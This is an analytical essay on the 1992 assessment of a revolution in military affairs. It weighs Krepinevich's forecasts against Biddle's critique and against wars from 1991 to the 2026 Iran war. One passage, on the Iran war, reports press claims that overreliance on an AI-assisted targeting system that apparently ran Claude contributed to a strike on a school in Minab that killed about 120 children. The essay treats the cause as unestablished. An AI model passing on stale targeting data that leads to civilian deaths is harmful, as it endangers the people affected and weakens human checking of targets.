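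The historian Azar Gat objects that the Americans were not so far behind the Soviets. In the 1970s, at about the same time as the Soviet writings, the US Army and NATO were devising doctrines for using the new weapons to strike deep behind the front. William Perry, who directed Pentagon research and engineering, said in 1978 that precision-guided weapons "have the potential for revolutionizing warfare". Adamsky calls Gat's argument persuasive but replies that neither the weapons nor the doctrines were mature, and that most officials still thought of the technology as a way to do existing jobs better.

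His reply works for the question of who first had a general theory, but less well for the question of who was preparing for the change. The Americans were building the equipment and writing doctrine for it while the Soviets fell behind in electronics. The United States got further with the revolution than the Soviet Union did, despite lacking the theory, which counts against the view that diagnosing a revolution early is the key to benefiting from it.

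The cultural explanation is also hard to test. ONA was an American office staffed by Americans, and Adamsky calls its success an exception that proves the rule. A simpler explanation covers most of the same facts. The Soviets faced the new weapons and had a huge staff whose job was to think about such developments, while the Americans had a pressing use for the weapons in Europe and little reason to look beyond it.

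### What a rival's writings can show

A rival's alarm can be good evidence because the rival has a lot to lose by being wrong. The Soviet writings are more credible still because Soviet military power rested on large numbers of tanks and men, so officers who wrote that quality was overtaking quantity were admitting that their own strength was losing value. Some of them also wrote in a classified journal for other officers, where propaganda would have served little purpose.

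The Soviet writers also had reasons to exaggerate. Military planners generally prepare for the worst case, and a general who wants more money for microelectronics will find it useful to describe the enemy's electronics as revolutionary. The CIA reported that Soviet leaders were trying hard to acquire such technology, legally and by theft.

A more serious problem is that the United States was encouraging the Soviet alarm. Marshall recalls in his foreword that when ONA saw how concerned the Soviets were, it concluded that further American investment in reconnaissance-strike systems would usefully "intensify those concerns". According to Adamsky, senior Pentagon officials reasoned the same way. American programs alarmed Soviet writers, and their alarm became an argument for more American programs. By the mid-1980s nobody in Washington could easily tell how much of the alarm came from the Soviets'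 independent judgment of the technology and how much the United States had deliberately caused. Krepinevich's discussion of the Soviet writings does not mention this.

The Soviet writings also gave almost no information about timing. In 1988 the working group that Marshall chaired with Charles Wolf noted that Soviet authors seldom discussed whether a particular innovation was feasible, what it would cost or when it would arrive. They assumed that whole families of new technology would eventually appear and worked out the consequences, which is a sensible way to think about the form of a future war. ONA started from these writings, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its own dates later slipped by decades.

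A rival's intentions are hard to judge in any case. In 1995 BDM, a Pentagon contractor, completed a study of Soviet intentions based on interviews with former senior defense officials. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) presents the interviews as proof that American intelligence had been wrong for decades. One Soviet general recalled an episode that no doctrinal journal would have printed. At a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. He "trembled" when his officers asked him to push a button, and wanted to be sure that it was only an exercise.

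Marshall read Soviet texts himself instead of relying on official summaries. In the 1970s he hired specialists to interview Soviet émigrés, whom the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency generally ignored as too biased. Adamsky concludes that ONA understood the Soviet theory better than the rest of the American intelligence and defense community did. He also says that ONA drew its insights about the nature of warfare from Russian perceptions of it, not from direct study.

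If that is right, ONA's achievement was to recognize the importance of an idea that larger agencies already had in their files. General William Odom had also taken the Soviet theory seriously, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had campaigned through the 1980s for more attention to accurate weapons. Recognizing someone else's good idea is a rarer skill than it sounds, but it depends on a rival having already developed the idea.

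### The 1920s and 1930s

Krepinevich compared 1992 to the early 1920s. Marshall chose the period between the world wars partly because American military institutions had changed little enough since then for the lessons to carry over. But he also recalled that Soviet theoretical writings had first brought the period to his attention as a model, so the historical evidence was not fully independent of the Soviet evidence. ONA later paid for much of the research on interwar innovation, which is a reason to look for historians who reached other conclusions, though it does not make the research wrong.

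The central case is the fall of France. In *Cavalry to Computer*, his 1994 article for The National Interest, Krepinevich writes that British and French armored forces in 1940 were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. He therefore attributes Germany's six-week victory to the blitzkrieg concept and the panzer divisions created to carry it out, rather than to better equipment.

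Aircraft carriers provide a second comparison. Britain had carriers, but the Royal Air Force controlled the planes on them, and the Royal Navy used them largely to find the enemy and warn its battleships. American naval officers judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch, and so learned to use it as a striking weapon. The Japanese navy learned this too. A new concept gives the largest advantage when the opponent has missed it. Because the American and Japanese navies both adapted, neither dominated the other as Germany dominated its opponents on land from 1939 to 1942.

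Krepinevich infers from such cases that winners differ from losers more in their concepts and organization than in their equipment. He argues that major powers usually get new technology fairly quickly, and that the ones that fall behind do so because they fail to change how they fight.

The inference is plausible, but his own account of why Germany changed makes it less useful as advice. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and planes. The army had no old equipment to protect and plenty of time to think, and it had to find a way to win quickly because it would lose another long war. Britain, by contrast, could hope to keep its army off the Continent. An American defense secretary in 1992 could not have recreated the German conditions and would not have wanted to. The United States had just won a war with a very large stock of equipment,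 which put it closer to the position of France after 1918.

Krepinevich was also unsure whether civilian industry would help the armed forces of the 1990s as much as it had between the wars. In the interwar years, a fast-growing commercial aviation industry supported military aircraft, and even with small budgets the American government helped to develop more than ten medium and heavy bombers and over two dozen fighters.

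### Ten revolutions since the fourteenth century

The 1994 article extends the argument over seven centuries. Its ten revolutions are as follows.

| Revolution | Period | New equipment | New concepts or organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 14th century | Six-foot yew longbow | Archers fighting beside dismounted men-at-arms |
| Artillery | 15th century | Longer, cheaper cannon and better gunpowder | Siege trains |
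| Sail and shot | 1490s to 1650 | Heavy guns on sailing ships | Ships fight with guns instead of boarding parties |
| Fortress | 16th century | Low, thick walls with bastions | None named |
| Gunpowder | 1550s to 1630s | Muskets that could pierce plate armor | Long lines of men firing in turn |
| Napoleonic | About 1800 | Lighter, standardized cannon | Mass conscription and self-sufficient divisions |
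| Land warfare | Mid-19th century | Railroads, telegraph, rifled guns | Rapid movement of large armies, later entrenchment |
| Naval | 1840s to 1910s | Steam, metal hulls, submarines | Submarine blockade and convoys |
| Interwar | 1918 to 1939 | Better engines, aircraft, radio and radar | Panzer divisions, carrier groups, bomber forces |
| Nuclear | From 1945 | Nuclear warheads, then ballistic missiles | Deterrence and dedicated nuclear forces |

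Several of these cases fit the inference well. The Dutch made slow-loading muskets effective in the 1590s by drilling soldiers to fire in ranks, which was a change in method. French armies under Napoleon combined existing improvements so well that other European powers needed at least a decade to compete.

Wealth mattered in other cases on the list. Richer rulers could afford artillery and used it to subdue poorer neighbors, which made them richer still. France led the early stages of the nineteenth-century naval revolution, with steam power in 1846 and the first seagoing ironclad fleet soon afterwards. Krepinevich says that Britain then overtook it through economic strength and a financial system that could draw on that strength. The fortress revolution hardly fits his definition, which requires a change in organization, because he names no such change for it.

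The article also shows that an advantage may be brief. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship meant to make all others obsolete, but by 1910 Germany had partly offset Britain's lead. Japan built a first-rate carrier force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, but could not keep up with a richer and equally determined enemy. Concepts and organization may decide a campaign, as they did in 1940, but wealth has more influence on who wins a long war.

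### Selection, definition and politics

The most obvious objection is that the list contains only successes. Gray (2006) points out in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* that the argument risks being circular. Krepinevich defines a revolution as a change that dramatically increases military effectiveness, so a bold reorganization that failed cannot count as one. A reader who sees only the successes will naturally conclude that bold reorganization works.

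Krepinevich can partly answer this objection because his cases include losers, such as France in 1940 and the Royal Navy's carriers. Comparing losers with winners who had similar equipment is better than studying winners alone. But the losers on his list all changed too little, and he also needed losers that changed a great deal and guessed wrong. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Army reorganized its divisions to fight on atomic battlefields, then abandoned the design a few years later. Without such cases, the list cannot show how often reorganizing around a new technology succeeds, which a defense secretary would want to know.

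Historians also disagree about what counts as a military revolution. Gray quotes the historian Jeremy Black, who wrote in 1995 that there are "no agreed-upon criteria" for measuring military change or identifying a revolution. Krepinevich compares the critical point to water freezing at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but there is no comparable way to measure when warfare reaches that point. Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox count five great military revolutions, including the creation of the modern state and the First World War, and distinguish them from the smaller changes that armed forces choose to make. The historian John Guilmartin suggested that a revolution occurs when a class of people who had played no significant part in war discover that they can. Patrick (1994), in *Reflections on the Revolution in Military Affairs*, an essay written at a defense contractor, found this a helpful test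 of how deep a change goes, though many generally accepted revolutions fail it.

Long-range precision weapons might transform warfare whether or not the fortress revolution deserves its name, but Krepinevich relied on his count of past revolutions for one claim. In the 1992 text he saw a "clear" trend over two centuries toward shorter intervals between revolutions. By his own dates, the nuclear revolution was complete by about 1960, some twenty years after the interwar one. The revolution he was forecasting would break the trend, because it would mature in 2002 at the earliest, more than forty years after the nuclear one.

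Gray's main objection is that war gets its meaning from its political context. He argues that French, British and American observers in the 1930s would have learned more from studying Hitler than panzer divisions, because the danger came from a government determined to fight, whatever methods its army used. Gray also thinks the usual account of 1940 gives too much credit to the new way of fighting. The German attack depended heavily on extraordinary mistakes by the French high command and on some German infantry units that fought very well in an old-fashioned way. If so, the case cannot show how much the new concepts contributed. Germany also lost both world wars despite having arguably the finest army in each.

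Krepinevich had already conceded part of this. He wrote that perceptions of likely enemies, "more than anything else", determine whether armed forces fully exploit a revolution. America and Japan did better with carriers than Britain partly because each could prepare for one war against the other, while Britain had to prepare for three kinds of war. This weakens the interwar analogy, because the United States had no such enemy in 1992. His reading of history implied that the Pentagon would have more trouble exploiting the revolution than the Navy had with carriers.

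Gray thinks the idea of revolutionary change is defensible if people use it modestly, and he warns that skeptics, himself included, had played down technology too much. An army with high morale and a good doctrine can still lose to one with much better weapons.

### Biddle and the case for continuity

The political scientist Stephen Biddle agrees with Krepinevich that how an army uses its weapons matters more than the weapons themselves, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about change. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that armies found the basic answer to modern firepower in 1917 and 1918 and that it still works.

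By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could kill almost anyone who crossed open ground. Some armies learned to attack anyway, using methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out and move in small groups from cover to cover, while other weapons force the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, armor and artillery protect one another's weak points, which is called combined arms. Defenders also hide and disperse. They arrange their positions in depth, so that breaking through the first line does not break the whole defense, and they hold back reserves to counterattack.

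On this view, better weapons mainly hurt armies that have not mastered these methods. Exposed troops die faster and at greater distances than they did in 1918, but troops who use cover well are only somewhat worse off, because a precise missile is of little use against a target nobody has found. The same technology can therefore look revolutionary against one opponent and disappointing against another. Many armies never master the modern system because it requires well-trained junior leaders whom their superiors trust to act alone.

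Patrick had made a similar point about two equally advanced opponents. He compared them to the armies on the Western Front, where each side's observers could call down artillery on anything that moved. Both dug in, and the better they hid, the more trouble they had finding each other. He thought two forces with the new sensors and missiles would also put survival first and probably reach a stalemate.

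Krepinevich had anticipated some of this with his contest between hiders and finders. He thought a finder with a large enough lead in information was likely to win, while Biddle expects competent hiders on land to remain hard to find. Who is right depends on how well sensors can pick out small, scattered groups in woods and towns, which neither the Soviet writings nor the history of the 1930s could settle.

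Biddle's theory is about armies fighting to take and hold ground. A carrier on the open ocean or a satellite in orbit has far fewer places to hide than an army on land. His objection therefore applies much more to Krepinevich's forecast that tanks and close combat would become less central than to the forecasts about large warships and satellites.

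## What wars from 1991 to 2026 showed

Biddle and Krepinevich disagree about what happens when a force with excellent sensors and precise weapons meets an army that knows how to hide. Combat could settle the question, but for three decades after the Cold War the United States mostly fought much weaker opponents. In 1992 Krepinevich cited battles that had plainly demonstrated a revolution: the fall of France in 1940, the Battle of Britain, and the Coral Sea in 1942, where the American and Japanese fleets fought with aircraft, without coming within sight of each other. Each was fought between major powers. He thought nothing comparable had happened since, and he did not make an exception for the Gulf War.

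### Guided bombs and missing Scuds in 1991

Krepinevich's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2003) reports that guided weapons made up only 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991. Air Power Australia's *Desert Storm An Analytical Perspective* puts their share by weight at 8.4 percent, or 7,400 of 88,500 tons. Television footage of cruise missiles flying through windows could easily have led viewers to think that guided weapons did most of the bombing. The coalition could not have used many more guided weapons, because few of its aircraft carried the pods that point a laser at a target. The American F-15Es had the newest pods, and they spent much of the war looking for Scud missiles.

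A small share of the bombs could still have done most of the important damage, but Congress's auditors at GAO found reasons to doubt the stronger versions of this claim. Manufacturers had advertised one laser-guided bomb per target, but GAO calculated that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions per target counted as a success. The F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 41 to 60 percent of its bombs, very good by earlier standards but well below the 80 percent that the Air Force had reported. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* also reports that cloud, smoke and even humid air interfered with the sensors. Pilots sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck. GAO had worried about the same weakness in Assault Breaker's radar ten years earlier.

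The search for mobile Scud launchers tested the "finders" more directly, and they did badly. Commanders first concentrated on Iraq's air defenses and airfields, and turned to the mobile launchers only four days into the campaign. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, had called the Scuds "militarily insignificant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. He had underestimated the political effect of a few inaccurate missiles landing in Israel. Allied aircraft had flown 2,493 sorties against Scud targets by the end of the war, according to the same magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

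Commandos reported finding nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman, but the Air Force's survey of the war found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Combat Aircraft's *Facing missile threat*, written 27 years later, calls the results "inconclusive and hotly debated". The Iraqi crews hid, drove out to fire, and drove away, without using advanced countermeasures. They did this in a desert, where launchers should have been easy to find, and against an enemy with complete control of the air.

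This mixed record explains why ONA called the war a "glimpse" of the revolution. The United States had taken nearly six months to connect its systems, and an opponent who attacked during the build-up would have faced a much less impressive force. Krepinevich thought the decisive step was still to come: joining the networks that find targets and check the damage to the networks of weapons. He compared the war to Cambrai in November 1917, when massed British tanks broke into the German lines and the Germans took back most of the ground within three weeks. An officer would have been wrong to conclude from Cambrai either that tanks would win every battle or that they were a failure.

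Many other observers drew conclusions sooner. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991), published within days of the ceasefire, described an emerging idea of war, "what could be seen could be killed", as partly validated by the destruction of the Iraqi army. Rochlin and Demchak describe a rush to compile "lessons learned", accompanied by "widespread cheering" for high technology. To the historian Malkasian, the victory seemed to promise that new weapons could win wars more cheaply and without large ground forces.

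The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, recounts that one camp of theorists credited the victory to stealth aircraft and guided missiles, while another credited it to training, skill and dedication. Both believed the war had proved them right. Because the result fit both theories, it was not a very good test of either. To separate the effects of technology and skill, somebody had to ask what would have happened if the Iraqis had fought better or the Americans had carried older equipment.

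### Biddle and the Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, tried to answer that question. He started from the coalition's low losses. Of its 795,000 troops, 240 died in the attack, which is fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

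Biddle shows that the popular explanation, that air power had destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight before the ground war began, cannot be complete. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The elite Republican Guard had lost less than 24 percent of its tanks, and many of its crews fought when the Americans reached them. By his most cautious count, the crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back, which is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

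Better American tanks do not explain it either. The Marines mostly drove tanks from the 1960s, without the heat-detecting sights of the Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And in hundreds of earlier mock battles at the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s had almost always lost to a skilled opposing force equipped as if it had Soviet T-72s.

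Biddle argues that American technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than the same mistakes would have been in earlier wars. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on February 26, 1991, and named after a line on the map. An American cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a Republican Guard brigade. One troop, with nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles in all, while their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

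The Iraqis had made this much easier. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only features on a flat landscape, so they showed the Americans where to aim, and tank rounds passed straight through them. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their vehicles and take shelter when they heard explosions, and many apparently mistook the first American tank rounds for another air raid. Air power therefore helped win the battle even though it destroyed few of the tanks there.

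Biddle could test this account because the Army, DARPA and a research institute had reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation, vehicle by vehicle, and could rerun it with some of the conditions changed.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Heat-detecting sights and control of the air | 2 |
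| No warning | Sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Neither mistake | Sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither advantage | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Both, but with a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

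Almost 50 vehicles would have been more than 70 percent of the American force. In that run the Iraqis lost about 30 vehicles, instead of the 86 they lost in the simulation of the real battle. The American sights worked through a sandstorm but could not detect a tank below ground level, so properly dug-in crews stayed hidden until the Americans came close, and then fought them on nearly equal terms.

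This is strong evidence that skill mattered, but the second and third rows of the table give some support to the view that technology decided the outcome, because an Iraqi brigade that corrected only one of its two mistakes still faced annihilation. Biddle accepts this and concludes that a defender against the most advanced technology has to be nearly perfect, which few armies are. For a secretary of defense who expected to fight middling opponents, it probably made little practical difference whether technology always won or won unless the enemy made almost no mistakes.

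The simulation covers only one battle, and no computer reproduces fear and confusion well. It is also little help in judging the air campaign against headquarters, bridges and power stations, the kind of attack that most interested the Soviet theorists. But it bears directly on one part of the 1992 forecast. The largest ground battles of the war were frontal attacks by tanks, usually within about two kilometers of the enemy, so the tank, the first sunset system on Krepinevich's list, was still central to the fighting.

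Biddle also drew a conclusion about budgets. Enthusiasts for the RMA wanted the Pentagon to abandon heavy armor and carriers quickly and to protect spending on new weapons at the expense of training. He thought this would be a serious mistake, because a less skilled military would waste its own good equipment and become vulnerable to other militaries' equipment. His criticism applies more to those enthusiasts than to the 1992 assessment, which advised against scrapping older systems.

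The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that China's armed forces, like the enthusiasts, took the RMA and joint operations as the war's main lesson, though their documents also mention the need for better personnel. The article argues that this was a misreading, for Biddle's reasons. Even if it was, the belief led a potential rival of the United States to start preparing for the kind of war that ONA described.

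### Kosovo, Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq

Guided weapons became much more common in the next three American campaigns. In Issues in Science and Technology, Krepinevich puts their share of the weapons dropped by aircraft at about 30 percent in the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, roughly 60 percent in Afghanistan from 2001, and 70 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 share was ten times the 1991 share, but a tenfold rise in the share of guided weapons does not necessarily mean the tenfold gain in military capability that he had thought possible in 1992.

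The bombs also improved. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) describes the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into one guided by satellite signals. Laser-guided bombs need clear air, but the new bombs could hit a known position through cloud, which dealt with one of the main problems GAO had found. B-2 bombers dropped 652 of them on Serbian targets in 1999, and half landed within about four meters of the aiming point, closer than the 13 meters the military had asked for. The figure was about 150 meters for bombers using unguided bombs against defended targets in North Vietnam in the 1960s.

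Information traveled faster as well. In 1991 the daily list of targets took several days to prepare, and somebody had to fly it to the Navy's carriers because the services' communications systems were incompatible. By 2003 American forces could sometimes attack within minutes of receiving a report, as they did when they believed Saddam Hussein was in a Baghdad restaurant. Predator drones watched for targets for long periods and could also fire missiles. In Afghanistan, small teams of special forces found Taliban positions and directed aircraft to them.

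Krepinevich called it "probably premature" to conclude that his forecast had come true. He pointed out that American advisers with air support had helped to stop a large North Vietnamese offensive in 1972, against a far stronger enemy than the Taliban. The Iraqi army of 2003 used old tanks without air cover and would have been familiar to the Germans of 1940. The real tests would come from opponents who could hit ports, air bases and ships at long range. In a large American exercise in 2002, a minor adversary with such weapons had damaged or destroyed more than a dozen ships of a Navy battle group.

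Watts was more willing to see a revolution in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To him, the defeat of Iraq's armored forces seemed to give "strong support" to Marshall and Krepinevich's argument that an old way of fighting stands little chance in open battle against a new one. He was a sympathetic judge who had worked for Marshall, taken Marshall's advice on which weapons to study, and published with the think tank that Krepinevich directed. An Army War College study, based on interviews with 176 participants, some of them Iraqi, reached a conclusion closer to Biddle's. As summarized in StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003), it credited both new technology and the much greater skill of the coalition's troops. The 2003 invasion was flawed as a test in the same way as the 1991 war, because the Americans were ahead in both technology and skill.

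Marshall had imagined two reconnaissance-strike complexes fighting each other at long range. Watts acknowledged that by 2007 this had "not yet materialized", because only the United States could afford the weapons and the networks, including the satellites that guided the new bombs. Armored divisions and blitzkrieg tactics had been much easier to copy during the Second World War. Watts also conceded that the change could just as reasonably be called evolution, since it had begun sixty years earlier with the first guided weapons of that war.

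### The insurgency and the "streetfighter" state

The invasion of Iraq took about three weeks, and the fighting that followed lasted for years. About 140 of the roughly 4,400 American service members who died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011 had died by May 1, 2003, when President George W. Bush declared the end of major combat operations. Roadside bombs killed more Americans than the Iraqi army had. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost power within weeks of the American invasion in 2001 and took it back in 2021, after nearly twenty years of war against far better-equipped forces.

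Parts of Krepinevich's "streetfighter" scenario are close to what happened in Iraq after 2003. The scenario ends with American troops occupying a country and facing insurgents who try to raise the cost "in time and blood".

Other parts of the scenario do not fit Iraq. The streetfighter was a state with capable leaders, a united population and probably nuclear weapons, and it planned its resistance from the start. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 2003. Its government collapsed, and the insurgency came from many groups, some of which spent much of their effort killing other Iraqis. In the scenario, occupation and insurgency come at the end of a long struggle, after missiles, hostages and attacks on satellites, but in Iraq they were nearly the whole problem.

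The resemblance is therefore partial, and the assessment deserves less credit for it than it may seem to. Krepinevich noted that insurgency, terrorism and subversion had been the most common kind of conflict since 1945, so expecting more of them required no special insight. He gave unconventional warfare about a page in his survey of future operations and wrote that a closer look at how advanced forces might respond was outside the study's scope. A reader in 2003 would have learned from the assessment that an insurgency was possible, but very little about how to prevent or defeat one.

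The insurgencies are also weaker evidence against the RMA than its critics sometimes claim. Krepinevich had defined the revolution by its effect on warfare between armed forces, and nothing in Iraq after 2003 showed that precision weapons were ineffective against tanks or air bases. The insurgencies did show that success in that sort of battle might not decide a war. Watts thought American superiority had partly caused the problem, because it left opponents who could not hope to survive in the open with two main choices, nuclear weapons or "the brutal ambush tactics of insurgents and terrorists".

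### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first long war in which both sides had large numbers of guided weapons and could watch most of the battlefield. Cheap drones made a tiny reconnaissance-strike complex affordable for an infantry company, whereas Watts had believed that only the richest country could afford to link sensors and weapons in this way. A soldier with a small camera drone can find a vehicle several kilometers away and pass its position to an artillery battery, or a second soldier can fly an explosive drone into it.

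By the middle of 2025 Oryx, which counts equipment losses from photographs and videos, had recorded about 4,000 Russian tanks destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Many surviving tanks fired from well behind the front, much like the supporting role Krepinevich had expected for armor. Both armies still wanted tanks, however, and Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's explosive drones never reached their targets.

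The results at sea were more one-sided. Two Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. By early 2024 Ukraine, which had almost no large warships, said missiles and explosive boats had disabled about a third of the fleet. Russia moved most of its major ships away from Crimea, and Ukraine resumed exporting grain by sea. This fits the forecast that large surface ships would become vulnerable and the expectation that Biddle's argument would apply less at sea. But the Black Sea is small and enclosed, and the *Moskva* was an old ship with old defenses. An American carrier group in the Pacific would be much harder to find and hit.

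Manned aircraft remained important but could operate less freely. Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian air force could safely fly over the other side's territory, mainly because of ground-based missiles, so pilots released glide bombs from tens of kilometers behind their own lines. Those bombs were among Russia's most destructive weapons. Aircraft were also vulnerable on the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack several bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which roughly 10 were destroyed.

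In Ukraine the front hardly moved for long periods, despite the many precise weapons in use. A supporter of the RMA might have expected such weapons to bring quick and decisive campaigns, and Watts had judged that guided munitions strengthened the attacker. Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometers around Kharkiv in September 2022, where the Russians had spread their troops thinly. But its large offensive in the summer of 2023 gained less than 20 kilometers on the main axis, where the Russians had laid deep minefields and built several lines of defense.

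There are two good explanations for this, and they overlap. One is that an army has to concentrate troops and vehicles to break through, and under constant observation by sensors it cannot do so without drawing fire. Small groups can survive by hiding, but they cannot advance far or hold much ground. Patrick predicted something like this in 1994, when he compared two forces with the new technology to the armies on the Western Front.

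Biddle gave the other explanation in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Back in the Trenches". He argued that attackers in Ukraine succeeded against shallow, poorly held defenses and failed against deep, well-prepared ones, as attackers had in both world wars. He also argued that the tank losses were not unusual by the standards of those wars. Countermeasures helped the defenders too. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that jamming had cut the hit rate of American satellite-guided Excalibur shells to below 10 percent, and that Ukraine had stopped using them.

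On the evidence up to 2025, Biddle was closer to right about breakthroughs on land, and Krepinevich about how armies would find and kill each other. Krepinevich expected smaller weapons, fire from beyond the line of sight, more drones and an endless cycle of countermeasures, all of which became routine in Ukraine. But he also hoped that a force could open an "information gap" large enough to disable an enemy without first beating most of its army. Neither Russia nor Ukraine managed that. The war cannot show whether the United States would have, because neither side had air power close to America's.

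### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, with American air power fully engaged. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Maven uses AI to sort through intelligence and help officers choose what to attack.

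Krepinevich had described simultaneous attacks across a whole country, based on profiles of the enemy that planners would build in peacetime. The first day of the Iran war came closer to that picture than anything in 1991. But planners can prepare target lists long in advance, so the number of targets alone does not show how much the AI sped up the work or how long anyone spent checking each target. It also does not measure what destroying them achieved.

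One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

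Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The cause of the confirmed deaths has not been established. Outdated intelligence is a plausible explanation. It would not show that the AI chose the school, but the software could still have contributed, because passing on an old record quickly can make it harder for someone to notice that the record is old.

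Whatever the inquiry finds, Minab illustrates a problem that better guidance cannot solve. Watts had written that precision munitions need equally precise information about their targets. In 1991 the coalition often did not know where the Scuds were, so its aircraft searched and found little. A force that is confident in a long but outdated target list may do something worse, because its weapons will accurately hit the listed locations.

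The first day of the war in Iran tested the rival theories better than Iraq did in 2003, but still not well. Iran had many missiles and drones, and it had been one of the models for the streetfighter state. But its sensors and air force did not match those of the United States, so the war was more like the earlier American campaigns than a war between equals.

### The length of the wait

The war in Ukraine was the first from which analysts could tell the two readings apart with any confidence, and even then only in part. It came nearly thirty years after ONA's 1992 assessment, and a decade after the end of the period in which Krepinevich had expected the revolution to mature, 2002 to 2012. It took that long because capable opponents rarely fight each other, and in the meantime each American victory seemed to confirm what people already believed. The speed at which the technology developed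 had little to do with the delay.

Nobody assessing AGI could wait decades for wars to test their conclusions. AI systems change within months, and the Pentagon took longer than that to explain a single strike in which AI may have played a part. By the time investigators understand what one system did in combat, the armed forces may well be using a different one. The clearest test would be a war between two countries that both had AGI, which would be a terrible way to learn whether an assessment was right.

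Biddle's work suggests a better source of evidence. Only five years after the Gulf War, without waiting for another war, he separated the effects of skill and technology by collecting detailed records of a battle and rerunning it in simulation with one condition changed at a time. The mock battles in the Mojave had also strongly suggested that good tanks were not enough. Tests of this kind can mislead, and Krepinevich had warned that people rig simulations. But these tests can produce an answer before a decision is made, if somebody keeps the records and is willing to test the case in which the favored technology fails.

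## How far the armed services accepted it: surveys, budgets and programmes

Most senior officers soon agreed with the 1992 assessment that warfare was changing, and the Pentagon had already paid to develop much of the technology. The services resisted when agreeing would have meant giving up some of their ships, aircraft or troops. Admirers of the assessment often describe a small office that saw a revolution coming before the armed services did, but this is wrong about the disagreement in the early 1990s.

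### Early agreement

William Perry, who became secretary of defense in 1994, thought a military-technical revolution had taken place in the 1970s and 1980s. Marshall recorded Perry's reasoning in the memo of May 1994. While Perry ran Pentagon research under President Carter, the administration kept the size of the force, bought fewer weapons and let readiness fall in order to protect research. This produced a "hollow force", in the memo's words, but larger budgets later paid for the weapons the research had made possible. The F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and the GPS satellites grew out of programs of the 1970s, and American forces used all three against Iraq in 1991.

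ONA was therefore describing existing technology, and few of its readers objected to the claim that these weapons were the start of a larger change. Lesser (1994), an Army colonel, reported a "general consensus" in the Defense Department and the Army that a revolution in military affairs had begun. FitzSimonds (1995) wrote in *The Coming Military Revolution* that all the services "generally accept" that they were in a period of profound change. He was a Navy captain working for ONA, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily others had reached his office's conclusion.

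FitzSimonds added that no service had formally described what the finished revolution would look like. Generals could therefore agree that a revolution was coming without committing themselves to anything.

The idea had also not spread far among ordinary officers. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), both then at ONA, complained that junior officers had published little about it and that the service colleges did not focus on it. They suspected that budget cuts had made people protective of existing programs, and that an organization that has just won a war sees little reason to change. The foreword to a 1995 Army War College study by Metz and Kievit still called the people working on the subject a "small band".

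### From the steering group to "transformation"

Perry set up the steering group in early 1994 to coordinate all the Pentagon's work on the RMA, and Marshall led it. This gave Marshall, ONA's director, an official role in the subject less than two years after the assessment, but he could still only give advice.

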